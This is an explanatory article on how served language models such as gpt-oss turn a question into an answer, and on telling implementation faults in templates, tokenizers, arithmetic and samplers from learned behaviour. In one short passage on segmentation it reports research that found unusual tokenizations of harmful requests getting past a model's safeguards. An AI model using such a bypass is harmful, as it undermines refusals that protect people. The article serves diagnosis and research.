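# Implementation failures in language models, and how to tell them from facts about the model

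## What happens between a question and a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of words and word fragments and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Other software then picks one fragment, adds it to the sequence and runs the program again. ChatGPT and its rivals produce their answers by repeating these steps. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. They then adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and can hold a conversation.

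People who use language models every day see strange behaviour, such as a model repeating a phrase without end, slipping into another language, or failing to copy an ordinary-looking word. Sometimes the model learned the behaviour, and the cause is in its weights. In other cases the weights are fine and the cause is an implementation failure, which is a fault in the software that packages the question, the chips that do the arithmetic, or the procedure that picks each word. These failures matter to anyone who studies the character or goals of AI systems, because a badly packaged question can produce an answer that looks very much like a personality trait.

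The *model's function* is the mapping that the weights define, in exact arithmetic, from a sequence of text units to probabilities for the next unit. The *served model* is everything that turns a user's request into an answer, including the weights and much other software and hardware. Most theories about language models concern the function, but users interact only with the served model.

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Peru?" into a service that runs gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI publicly released this model's weights, tokenizer and conversation format, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of its main parts. This makes it a better example than newer models whose developers don't publish these details.

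### Packaging the question

The serving software first places the six words in a chat template, the fixed markup that turns a conversation into one continuous sequence. OpenAI calls the template for gpt-oss "harmony". Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and keywords name its author: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. For the Peru question, the software writes a system message, which may hold a setting such as "Reasoning: low", then perhaps a developer message that lists available tools, then the user's words inside their own markers, and finally the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues.

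The model receives its conversation with the user as a single document that ends where the answer should start. Only the markup separates the user's words from the operator's instructions or the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicting instructions by the role marked on each message, with system ranked highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI also warns that using the format correctly is critical to getting the model's best performance. In a long conversation, for instance, the software should delete the model's reasoning from past turns before it sends the next question, and a company that hosts the model has to know to do this.

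The model works on numbers, so a tokenizer has to convert the text of the filled-in template. It cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes as an ordered set of merge rules learned from a body of text. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from the smallest units and keeps merging adjacent pairs, always applying the highest-priority rule that fits, until no rule does.

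A toy version needs only five letters and three rules:

1. i + n → in
2. t + h → th
3. th + in → thin

The word "thing" starts as five units: t, h, i, n, g. The first two rules both apply, but the rule for "in" has priority, so the sequence becomes t, h, in, g. The rule for "th" then gives th, in, g, and the last rule joins the first two units to give thin, g. No rule joins that pair, so the encoding stops. If the letters t, h, i, n and g are numbered 1 to 5 and the merged units "in", "th" and "thin" are numbered 6, 7 and 8, the model's input is 8, 5.

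Real tokenizers share some odd features of that result. The split ignores meaning, since "thing" is unrelated to "thin". Nothing in the number 8 indicates that the unit begins with a t, so a model has to learn such facts in training. The result also depends on the order of the rules. If the first rule had been h + i → hi, the tokenizer would have produced t, hi, n, g and then stopped, because neither of the remaining rules could apply.

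Tang and colleagues call the sequence that the rules assign to a text its canonical tokenization. Other sequences can spell the same text. In the toy vocabulary, 7, 6, 5 decodes to "thing", as does the canonical 8, 5, and a reader who saw only the decoded text could not tell which sequence produced it. But the model's function takes token sequences as input, so these are two different inputs, and it may not give them the same continuation.

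### From token numbers to probabilities

The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries. A token's number is only a label, and its size has no meaning, so the model first looks the number up in a table called the embedding, which holds one row of learned values for each entry. In gpt-oss, each row has 2,880 values. The Peru question, including its template, becomes a stack of rows, one for each token.

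The stack then passes through the model's layers, of which gpt-oss-120b has 36. Each layer has an attention step followed by a block that transforms each position separately. The attention step combines the values at each position with values from earlier positions, which is how information from "capital" and "Peru" gets to the place where the answer will begin. In gpt-oss, half of the attention steps look back over a window of only 128 tokens, and the other half look back over the whole text. The block that follows contains 128 sub-networks, known as experts. A small scoring step picks four of them for each token, and the block combines their results, so the model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for any one token. The attention step and the block each add their result to the running values, which then go to the next step.

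After the last layer, the model multiplies the 2,880 values at the final position against a second table, the unembedding, which again has one row per vocabulary entry. Each multiplication yields a single number, the logit: the raw score of that entry as the next token. (The sizes check out. Two tables of 201,088 rows with 2,880 values each come to about 1.16 billion numbers, which is the figure OpenAI gives for embedding and unembedding together.)

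Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of vocabulary entry i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

Suppose the model is about to produce the first word of its answer, and only three entries are high enough to matter: "Lima" with a logit of 5, "The" (as in "The capital is...") with 4, and "Cusco" with 1. These numbers are invented. Their exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 205.7, so the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1.3%.

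The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to all three would change nothing, while a lead of one point always makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. A slight error in a logit therefore has little effect when one token is far ahead, but it can change which token is most probable when two are nearly level. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In the example, the model's function assigns "Cusco" a probability of slightly over 1% even when computed perfectly, so a wrong answer about once in 75 requests would not be an implementation failure.

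### Picking a token on a shared machine

The model's function ends with those probabilities, and a separate procedure called the sampler then picks the next token, usually by a weighted random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this draw as the unsurprising reason why the same question gets different answers on different days. An operator can set the sampler's "temperature" to zero, which makes it take the most probable token every time; engineers call this greedy sampling. With the invented numbers, a greedy sampler would always answer "Lima", and a random one would do so roughly seven times in ten, with most of the remaining answers beginning "The".

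The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the whole computation to choose the next one. Each token becomes part of the input for every later choice, so small differences accumulate. If the sampler chose the most probable token 99% of the time at each step, a 200-token answer would have only about a 13% chance of consisting entirely of those tokens. If two runs first differ at the tenth token, every later token is computed from different text in each run.

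With gpt-oss, the word "Lima" does not come first. The harmony format divides the model's output into channels. The model normally begins in the analysis channel, where it writes out its reasoning, and then opens the final channel for its answer. A third channel, commentary, carries its calls to outside tools. When the model produces the marker that ends its message, the serving software translates the tokens back into text, sorts the text by channel and shows the user the final part. An error in that software's sorting could lose the answer or show the user private reasoning instead.

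Chips work most efficiently on many sequences at once, so the server groups requests from different users into a batch and runs them through the layers together. In exact arithmetic, batching would not change the results, because each request has its own rows and its sums include no one else's. Thinking Machines found that on real chips, the batch size can slightly change the numbers computed for each user. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person asking about Peru can't see or control.

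### Four accounts of what a language model is

A list of stages explains how an answer comes about, but not what sort of thing produced it or how that thing would respond to a different question. Researchers have proposed general theories to explain this, here called *accounts*. Four come up often when people try to explain odd behaviour.

The simulator account dates from 2022, and its main example was GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. On this view, the trained model resembles a law of physics because it is a fixed rule that extends any starting text, one sampled token at a time. The characters in the text are called "simulacra", and they can have beliefs and goals that the rule itself lacks, much as people can have plans though gravity has none. The model's behavior in one conversation is then mainly evidence about the character that the prompt set up. The account applies to the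 extent that training produced a predictor of text.

Shard theory began as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Alex Turner then worked, describes Turner and Quintin Pope's proposal that these values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. When a friend smiles at a joke, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to telling it, and those thoughts recur in similar situations. Udell and Noosphere89 extend the idea to machines, defining shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks (biological and artificial)". They focus on systems trained by reward and give less attention to other kinds of machine learning.

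The optimizer account comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is such a search, and it may produce a network that runs a search of its own. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour that serves a goal does not by itself show that the system is one. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in without searching for anything.

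The circuit account starts with a network's internal parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they labelled speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's values; that weights connect these features into circuits, which researchers can study as algorithms; and that similar features and circuits appear across different models. Their evidence came from an image classifier, where they traced, for example, how simple line detectors combine into curve detectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A later set of notes, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), describes the results as coming from tiny models with only attention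 layers.

These accounts explain the answer to the Peru question differently. Someone who holds the simulator account would attribute "Lima" to a helpful assistant character that the template called up. A shard theorist would look for a disposition to answer factual questions that earlier rewards had strengthened and the user's message had activated. Someone who holds the optimizer account could conclude almost nothing before looking inside the network, because it could reach "Lima" by either recall or search. A circuit researcher would try to find the features for "Peru" and "capital of" and the weights that connect them to the logit for "Lima".

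### What the four accounts take for granted

Despite these differences, the accounts all describe a language model as one fixed function that is computed exactly and whose output reaches the reader unchanged. This way of thinking is older and more widespread than these theories. Thinking Machines observe that people typically think of machine learning models as mathematical functions, which should have a single correct result. This idealization makes four separate assumptions, each about a stage that the Peru question went through.

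1. The function receives the text that the user wrote. If a prompt sets up a character, or a context switches on a shard, it has to be the prompt or context that the observer has in mind. What the function actually receives is a filled-in template after a tokenizer has cut it up. A missing marker, or old reasoning that the software should have deleted, gives the model a different document to continue, and the user's own screen shows no sign of it.

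2. Training covered every input unit. The accounts do allow for new situations. The simulator account makes much of the fact that a model can continue prompts nobody ever wrote, and Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns in mazes with red doors and then meets blue ones. In the case of text, the novelty lies in how familiar pieces fit together, and the assumption is that the pieces themselves are familiar. A vocabulary can nonetheless contain glitch tokens, entries that the model cannot handle normally and may be unable even to repeat.

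3. The same weights and the same arithmetic run each time. A law of physics does not change between Monday and Tuesday, and an algorithm that a researcher reads off the weights explains an answer only if those weights produced it. A hosting company may, however, load the weights in a coarser numerical format than the one in which the developers tested them, and the load on the server can shift the rounding from one request to the next.

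4. The output follows the function's own probabilities. The simulator account treats generated text as a run of draws from the distribution that the model learned, and anyone who infers a goal from a model's choices assumes that the choices reflect the model's own ranking. Samplers often apply further rules. One that keeps only the two most probable tokens would, on the invented numbers above, raise "Lima" from 72% to 73% and cut "Cusco" from 1.3% to nothing, and the user would be looking at a model that never gets the capital of Peru wrong.

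## Decide what the model is being compared with

Suppose a company hosts gpt-oss-120b, and its service answers the Peru question with "Cusco". With the invented numbers above, a random sampler will occasionally pick that answer even when everything works, but a greedy sampler that picks it has a bug. A user who expects a language model to know capital cities will call the answer wrong either way. Each judgment comes from comparing the served model with something else, called the *reference*. Two people who disagree about whether a model failed may be using different references.

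### Four possible references

The strictest reference is the model's function, meaning the weights run in exact arithmetic. By this standard, every served model is slightly off on practically every request, because chips keep a limited number of digits and round at each step. Nobody can compute this function exactly, since the exponentials in softmax generally have infinitely many digits, but engineers can approximate it with a slow, high-precision run and measure how much a fast run differs from it. The function starts with tokens and ends with probabilities, so a comparison with it can't reveal a faulty template or sampler.

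A reference implementation is a program that people agree to treat as correct. It usually comes from the developer, with its number format, template and settings written down. A fault is any difference from this program's results that exceeds an agreed margin. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the program, so two engineers can settle a dispute by running it. But its bugs become part of the standard. If the program uses a wrong constant in one layer, a host that uses the right constant counts as at fault until someone corrects the reference.

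The reference could also be the arithmetic that the developers used in training. Training fits the weights to a particular number format and rounding, so a server that rounds more finely departs from this reference even though it comes closer to exact arithmetic. Some developers release a model only in quantized form, and then the quantized version is the original. Outsiders rarely know the details of a developer's training arithmetic, which limits the use of this standard.

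Users who complain that a model has got worse are usually comparing it with its behaviour at release. Under this comparison, any drop in a test score or visible change in behaviour is a fault, whatever the cause. Small changes are hard to distinguish from noise. A score of 80% on 500 test questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a later score of 78% is very weak evidence that the model has changed. If the service had a bug on launch day, the bug is part of the reference, and fixing it counts as a fault.

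Release behaviour is good for noticing that something has changed, but a reference implementation is usually better for finding the cause, because an investigator can run it on the input that went wrong and compare the results stage by stage.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that we can't work out what a machine computes from its behaviour without making this choice. He did so in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and in lectures two years later. His target was functionalism, which in one version compares the mind to a program that the brain runs. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a lecture transcript.

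A machine that multiplies has limited storage and will eventually break down, so it won't give the right product for every pair of numbers. We can define "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the ordinary product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N exceeds the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. The two operations agree on every problem anyone will ever give the machine, so its record of answers fits both.

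A machine malfunctions only relative to the program it should be running, a point Burgess treats as the crucial step. The natural reply that the machine multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong therefore depends on which program that is. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the result as a circle, since we have to know which function a machine computes to recognise a breakdown, but have to set breakdowns aside to know the function. Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) points out that even a machine with a stuck gear could be working properly relative to a sufficiently eccentric program.

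Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could open the machine and see from the wiring what it will do with numbers it has never been given. They seem to be right, but this doesn't answer Kripke, because the wiring doesn't show which of the machine's outputs are faults. Another reader described a pocket calculator that displays "Error" above 10^99. The wiring explains the display, but it doesn't settle whether the calculator is failing to add or correctly performing an operation that includes the error message.

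The problem rarely troubles us with ordinary computers because people designed them and can say which program they meant the machine to run. Kripke contrasts such computers with an object that just fell from the sky, and trained weights are somewhere in between.

When we check whether a served model runs correctly, we can treat the weights like the design of a machine. Together with a reference implementation, they determine the correct probabilities for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. No record of behaviour could cover every input, because the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10^53 different inputs of ten tokens alone. A host that undertook to run gpt-oss can't excuse a bug by claiming to run a different function that includes it. The weights need a reference implementation because they are only a list of numbers, and different code could turn them into a different function.

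A model's weights don't determine what the function they compute should accomplish. Suppose a model adds correctly up to six digits and goes wrong beyond that. It may be adding with errors, or doing something that coincides with addition on short numbers. A circuit researcher might find the mechanism and predict every wrong answer, but to call those answers errors, the researcher needs a standard from outside the model, such as what users want from a sum.

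In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's behavior. From the intentional stance, you ask what a rational player with its information and goals would do. From the design stance, you rely on how its makers designed the program and assume that the parts work. From the physical stance, you reason from the computer's physical condition. Dennett reserved the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

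His advice suits serving software well because engineers designed that software. An observer who suspects an assistant of being evasive can set that idea aside and check whether the template lost a marker. The weights offer no such intermediate step because nobody designed their inner workings, and circuit research is partly an attempt to reconstruct a design afterwards. Kripke's difficulty of knowing when to switch also remains, since a sound model can give a bizarre answer to a bizarre prompt and a broken service can produce fluent, sensible-looking prose.

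### Whether software can malfunction

Philosophers of computing have tried to classify the ways in which a computation can go wrong. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, argue that malfunction, as philosophers usually understand it for artefacts, is only one of them. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, describe their scheme as a refinement of Alan Turing's distinction between faults in a program's physical execution and faults in its design. It has four categories:

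- Mistakes are conceptual errors that arise when people responsible for different levels of a system misunderstand one another. A host that never realises it should delete a model's old reasoning makes one.
- Failures are material errors, such as a poor implementation of a sound requirement.
- Slips are errors of syntax or meaning in the code, which programming tools usually catch.
- Operational malfunctions are hardware failures while the program runs.

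Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in *On malfunctioning software* (2014) that, strictly speaking, a copy of a program can't malfunction. They separate dysfunction, where an artefact fails to do its job, from misfunction, where it does the job but with harmful and avoidable side effects. Suppose a programmer means to multiply x and y but writes x + y. Every copy of the program then adds correctly, so no copy is worse than the others and the error is in the design. If a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) garbles a correct program, the fault is in the compiler. They do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if comparable software does the same job without the side effect.

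de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument presupposes "complete control" and "self-containedness": that software fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on, and that it depends on nothing else. A case from 2008 shows the difficulty. An update to the game EVE Online used a file name, boot.ini, that Windows also used for a start-up file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the game's design. On Buda and colleagues' reading, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers too, for not blocking the deletion of such a file. Served models strengthen the objection, since one company may train the weights, another write the serving software and a third run the chips. de Haas and Houkes conclude that the question of what failed, and why, generally has no single clear answer.

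Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further than Floridi and colleagues and argues that hardware faults don't count as miscomputation either. If a logic gate is built to compute AND, but its sensitivity to voltage shifts until it computes OR, Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned but holds that it now computes OR correctly. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, defines miscomputation as computing in a way that violates a norm, so an explanation has to cover both what the system should compute and what it actually computes. The dispute is largely about how to use the word "miscomputation", but Tucker's version is more useful for diagnosis, because a faulty service also computes something, and an investigator who works out what it computes has usually found the bug.

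The argument about copies also applies to trained weights. Two intact copies of the gpt-oss weights define the same function, so if one can't repeat a certain word, neither can the other, and downloading the file again won't help. The conclusion that the problem must then be a design error is harder to apply. The programmer who wrote x + y meant to multiply, so we know what the program should have been. Language model developers choose the training data and objective and test the result, but nobody writes down the correct probability of "Lima" after each possible prompt.

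Buda and colleagues argue that a machine-learning model has no proper functional specification, because its function emerges from the training data. They therefore treat the training sample, the training program and the learned model as one system, and count errors in the sample or the training program as design errors. They still need something to compare the outputs with. Their example is a face-recognition system that classifies a man whose features its training data associate with women. The label "female" would fit the pattern in the data but be false. Similarly, a language model that repeats a popular misconception may have predicted its training text well, even though the claim is false.

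### Four classes of odd behaviour

Since no single reference serves every purpose, it helps to sort odd behaviour by what departs from what.

A *learned anomaly* is strange behaviour that the weights produce when a system executes them correctly. Glitch tokens are an example, because the model mishandles them even in a faithful reference implementation. If comparable models repeat the same text without trouble, Floridi and colleagues might call this a misfunction of the type.

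A *configuration change* is a deliberate change to precision, prompt, settings or software that alters the model's behaviour. Suppose a host converts 16-bit weights to 4 bits to save memory, and the model then makes more mistakes in long calculations. The service is working as configured, and the problem shows up only when you compare it with the earlier configuration.

An *execution fault* occurs when the served model departs from what its own configuration specifies. For example, the greedy sampler that returned "Cusco" was configured to pick the most probable token but picked another.

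*Tolerated variation* means differences between runs that stay within the rounding error engineers accept. These tiny numerical differences can still produce very different texts. If "Lima" and "The" have almost equal logits and two people send the same question to a greedy sampler, the batch-size effect that Thinking Machines found could give one of them "Lima" and the other "The capital is Lima".

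The borders depend partly on what the host has promised. If it guarantees batch invariance, so that other people's requests never affect a result, those two answers reveal an execution fault. If it advertises the developer's original precision but runs a coarser one without telling customers, its engineers will see a configuration change, while its customers will see a departure from what it advertised.

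Only some of these cases break the assumption that one fixed function produced the answers. Glitch tokens don't, because the model's odd response to them is part of its function and would remain in exact arithmetic. They instead contradict the assumption that training covered every input unit. A general account of language models therefore can't dismiss them as implementation bugs.

Changing a model's precision replaces one fixed function with another, so pooling answers from before and after the change is misleading. Changing the prompt alters only the function's input. Execution faults vary in what they affect. If a template marker is lost, the function is intact but receives the wrong document. A broken sampler selects tokens incorrectly from correct probabilities. A chip that miscalculates changes the probabilities themselves, perhaps on only one server in ten. Strictly speaking, tolerated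 variation breaks the assumption of a fixed function, but seldom by enough to change the next token.

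## Check the text the model received: segmentation and chat templates

If the service that answered "Cusco" has a sound copy of the weights, the first place to look for the cause is the model's input, because every later stage works on whatever tokens arrive. The text on the user's screen doesn't reliably show what those tokens were, even when all the software works as its makers intended.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

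When a user types "strawberry", the model receives one or more token numbers instead of ten letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so learning how these tokens are spelled helps a model relate the two words.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters that tokens hide individual letters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, to count the most common letter in each of 1,001 words and word fragments. It was right 66.5% of the time with the canonical tokenization and 73.5% when each character had its own token. Segmentation therefore caused some of the errors, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong after the change. Splitting text into characters can also make results worse. On CUTE, an existing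 benchmark of spelling and letter tasks, it cut the same model's score from 68% to about 53%. A service that miscounts letters is usually running as configured, which makes the miscount a learned anomaly.

Numbers have a similar problem. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas people put the commas in from the right. One of the sums in the experiment was 8,492,079,913 + 4,877,278,482, which comes to 13,369,358,395. The two ways of grouping give:

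| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

In the right-hand column, the addition works group by group. The last groups give 913 + 482 = 1,395, so we write 395 and carry 1. Then 79 + 278 + 1 = 358. Next, 492 + 877 = 1,369, so we write 369 and carry 1, and 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. In the left-hand column, the last groups give 3 + 2 = 5, but the sum ends in the group 95, and its 9 comes from adding 991 and 848. The sum is one digit longer than the numbers above it, so all its boundaries have shifted, and its first group is in units of a hundred million while theirs are in units of ten million.

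On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping digits from the right raised the model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the weights contain no good method for adding long numbers.

### Prompts that stop inside a token

During training, the tokenizer splits whole documents, but a prompt can end anywhere. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of a prompt ending in "natural language processin". Any reader would add a "g", but a small Llama model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer has a single token for "processing", so the word never appeared in training as "process", "in", "g". The token "process" followed by "in" is therefore evidence that the next letter is something else. The model is working correctly, and the low probability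 results from a prompt that cuts a token in half.

The same effect explains the standard advice not to end a prompt with a space. In most vocabularies, a word's token includes the space before it. English prompts that end with a complete word and no space are generally safe.

In other kinds of text, a boundary between words or symbols can fall inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and in the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. German builds long words out of short ones, such as "Eigelb" (egg yolk) from "Ei" and "gelb". A tokenizer may cut "Eigelb" into "E", "igel" and "b", so the boundary between the two words falls inside "igel". In Python, "():" can be one token, so a prompt that ends after the closing bracket cuts that token in two.

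Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and supplied the first part of the repetition. When that part ended inside a token, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15% of the Chinese cases, 16% of the German cases and 5% of the code cases. When they moved the ending back to a token boundary, the figures were 94%, 89% and 88%. Larger models did no better than small ones, perhaps because they learn more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text. Many of the wrong continuations looked like careless mistakes, such as an extra space, a skipped character or a synonym.

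Software can repair the problem while the model runs. "Token healing" removes the last token of the prompt and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. It brought Qwen3-32B to 99% in Chinese, 83% in German and 94% in code. ByteSampler considers every token sequence that could cover the prompt. It reached 100% in all three, with about one extra run of the model per prompt. Chat users seldom need either method, since special markers separate their message from the reply. The problem can return if an application writes the first few words of the reply itself.

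### Answers that come back as different tokens

The tokenizer's rules determine how text is split into tokens, but they don't constrain which tokens the model samples. A model can produce "no" followed by "body", which decode to "nobody", and encoding that text again may give the single token "nobody". Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, counted such mismatches in text from three models. Re-encoding produced a different token sequence for between 4% and 9% of 25-token texts and between 34% and 66% of 400-token texts, although the mismatches never affected more than about 0.6% of the tokens.

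Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found far fewer. At most 5.2% of outputs and 0.08% of tokens changed in any of their twelve combinations of model and task. They left out some awkward cases, such as outputs that stopped in the middle of a character, and used different models and tasks, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Most of the changes merged tokens that the model had produced separately.

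This matters for conversations because a chat application often stores the model's reply as text and sends it back with the user's next message. The model's earlier words may then be split into different tokens from the ones it generated. One changed token in a thousand rarely has a visible effect, though an unlucky merge could produce a glitch token.

Re-encoding text is a greater risk in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A trainer that receives only text has to re-encode it, and may then adjust the weights for tokens the model never picked. When Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25, the training update changed roughly 0.56 times as much as it did when they switched to a different batch of answers. Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens, so the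 experiment measures how sensitive training is to such changes, not how much harm they usually cause.

Engineers can avoid the mismatch by keeping the original token numbers. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that passes token numbers from turn to turn and encodes only the new messages. According to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), other systems store each reply as both text and tokens, and reuse the stored tokens when the same text appears in a later request.

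### How well models cope with an unusual segmentation

Segmentation needs checking because it affects how well models perform. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the same questions in the canonical tokenization, in a random finer one, and as single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its canonical score on average with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

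Those averages are impressive for inputs that training never included, but some individual tests showed large losses. Qwen lost almost 27 points on one pronoun test when it received the text as single characters.

Models without instruction training did much worse at writing. When a request was split into single-character tokens, they produced strings like "Yoou" and "haviin", even though the replies sometimes fitted the request. Zheng and colleagues then gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B two small tests. Both versions could repeat an oddly split word correctly over 90% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, neither did much better than chance at picking the misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognise oddly split words but treat them as misspelled, and that the base version continues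 in the same misspelled style. A user would see a correctly spelled prompt and a garbled reply.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the comparison in 27 languages, with less reassuring results. Compared with canonical tokenization, random splits cost Gemma-3-12B an average of 9.9% of its score, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 23.7%. These losses were comparatively small in English and larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Longer inputs don't explain the losses, which largely remained when the alternative tokenization had nearly the same number of tokens as the original.

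The training data seem to be part of the cause. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random splits cut the accuracy of a canonically trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%, but that the same model's accuracy on letter and word puzzles stayed almost constant after it was fine-tuned on varied segmentations. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) reports that the tolerance develops gradually. The differences between the internal values that OLMo-2-7B computed for different segmentations of the same prompt shrank during training in most layers but did not disappear.

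Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on segmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work by Renato Geh and colleagues, who searched for unusual segmentations of harmful requests and found some that got past a model's safeguards without any change to the text. A refusal may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's general dispositions than it appears.

### When the template is wrong

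A faulty chat template can change the input more than an odd split does, because it alters the document the model continues. If the host's software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's message, the most likely continuation of the Peru question may be more of the user's message. If earlier replies lack the marker that ends a message, the model may write the user's next question after its own reply. Either result could be mistaken for confusion about the model's own identity.

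A training experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that much depends on this markup. They fine-tuned a small Llama base model to follow instructions, gave it requests one character at a time, and measured the share of words in its replies that appeared on a list of common English words. The share was 79% with the usual template, but 7% when they joined instruction and response without any markup in both training and testing. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels kept the model coherent, so a clear boundary seems to matter more than the particular symbols. The experiment doesn't show how much a template bug would harm a released model, because the version that failed had never learned a template.

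The start token can also appear twice. Many models expect one at the beginning of the input. Templates often include it, and many tokenizers add it automatically, so a program that fills in the template as text and then tokenizes the result may produce two. The extra token is easy to miss because software often hides special tokens when it displays text.

A wrong role marker can change how much authority the model gives a message, even when the message's text is correct. If a host's software labels the developer's rules as the user's, gpt-oss loses its cue for ranking them higher. It may then let a later user message override them, which an observer could mistake for disobedience. A marker can also be wrong when it looks right on the screen, because the reserved token that opens a message looks identical to the same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens. The model learned to treat only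 the reserved token as a boundary.

Stray whitespace can also do harm. If a single space follows the marker that opens the reply, the prompt may already contain the first character of the next token, which is the problem Xu and colleagues studied.

Software can introduce such errors in the middle of a conversation. Dong and Qin constructed six cases in which a program reapplied a chat template to an existing conversation, and the text changed in four. They also constructed nine cases in which a program read a tool call (the model's structured request to another program) and wrote it out again, and the text changed in all nine. A program therefore can't safely assume that it will get the same text back, though counts from constructed cases don't measure how often the text changes in real services.

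### Finding the fault

The first step is to print the exact token IDs that went into the model, along with the text of each token and with special tokens visible. The IDs have to come from the running system, because re-encoding text from a log produces the canonical tokenization, which may hide the mismatch you are looking for.

The next step is to run the developer's reference template and tokenizer on the same messages, with the same settings and date, and find the first position where the resulting token sequence differs from the one the model received.

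- If the sequences are identical, the host packaged the conversation as the developer specifies. The cause lies in the conversation itself, the weights or a later stage, unless the reference template has a bug of its own.
- If they differ in a marker, a role or a space, there is a template fault. Correct that one difference and run the request again, several times if the sampler is random. If the odd behaviour stops, you have probably found its cause. If it continues, the fault is real but doesn't explain this answer.
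- If the numbers differ but both sequences decode to exactly the same text, look for a re-encoded reply, a different version of the tokenizer, or a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens.

The final check is to rerun the request with the user's words segmented differently and the template's markers unchanged. Jain and colleagues call this an unusually clean test because, unlike a paraphrase, it leaves every character of the prompt unchanged. It helps to try several segmentations, since any one may cause its own errors, and to use greedy sampling so that random draws don't obscure the comparison.

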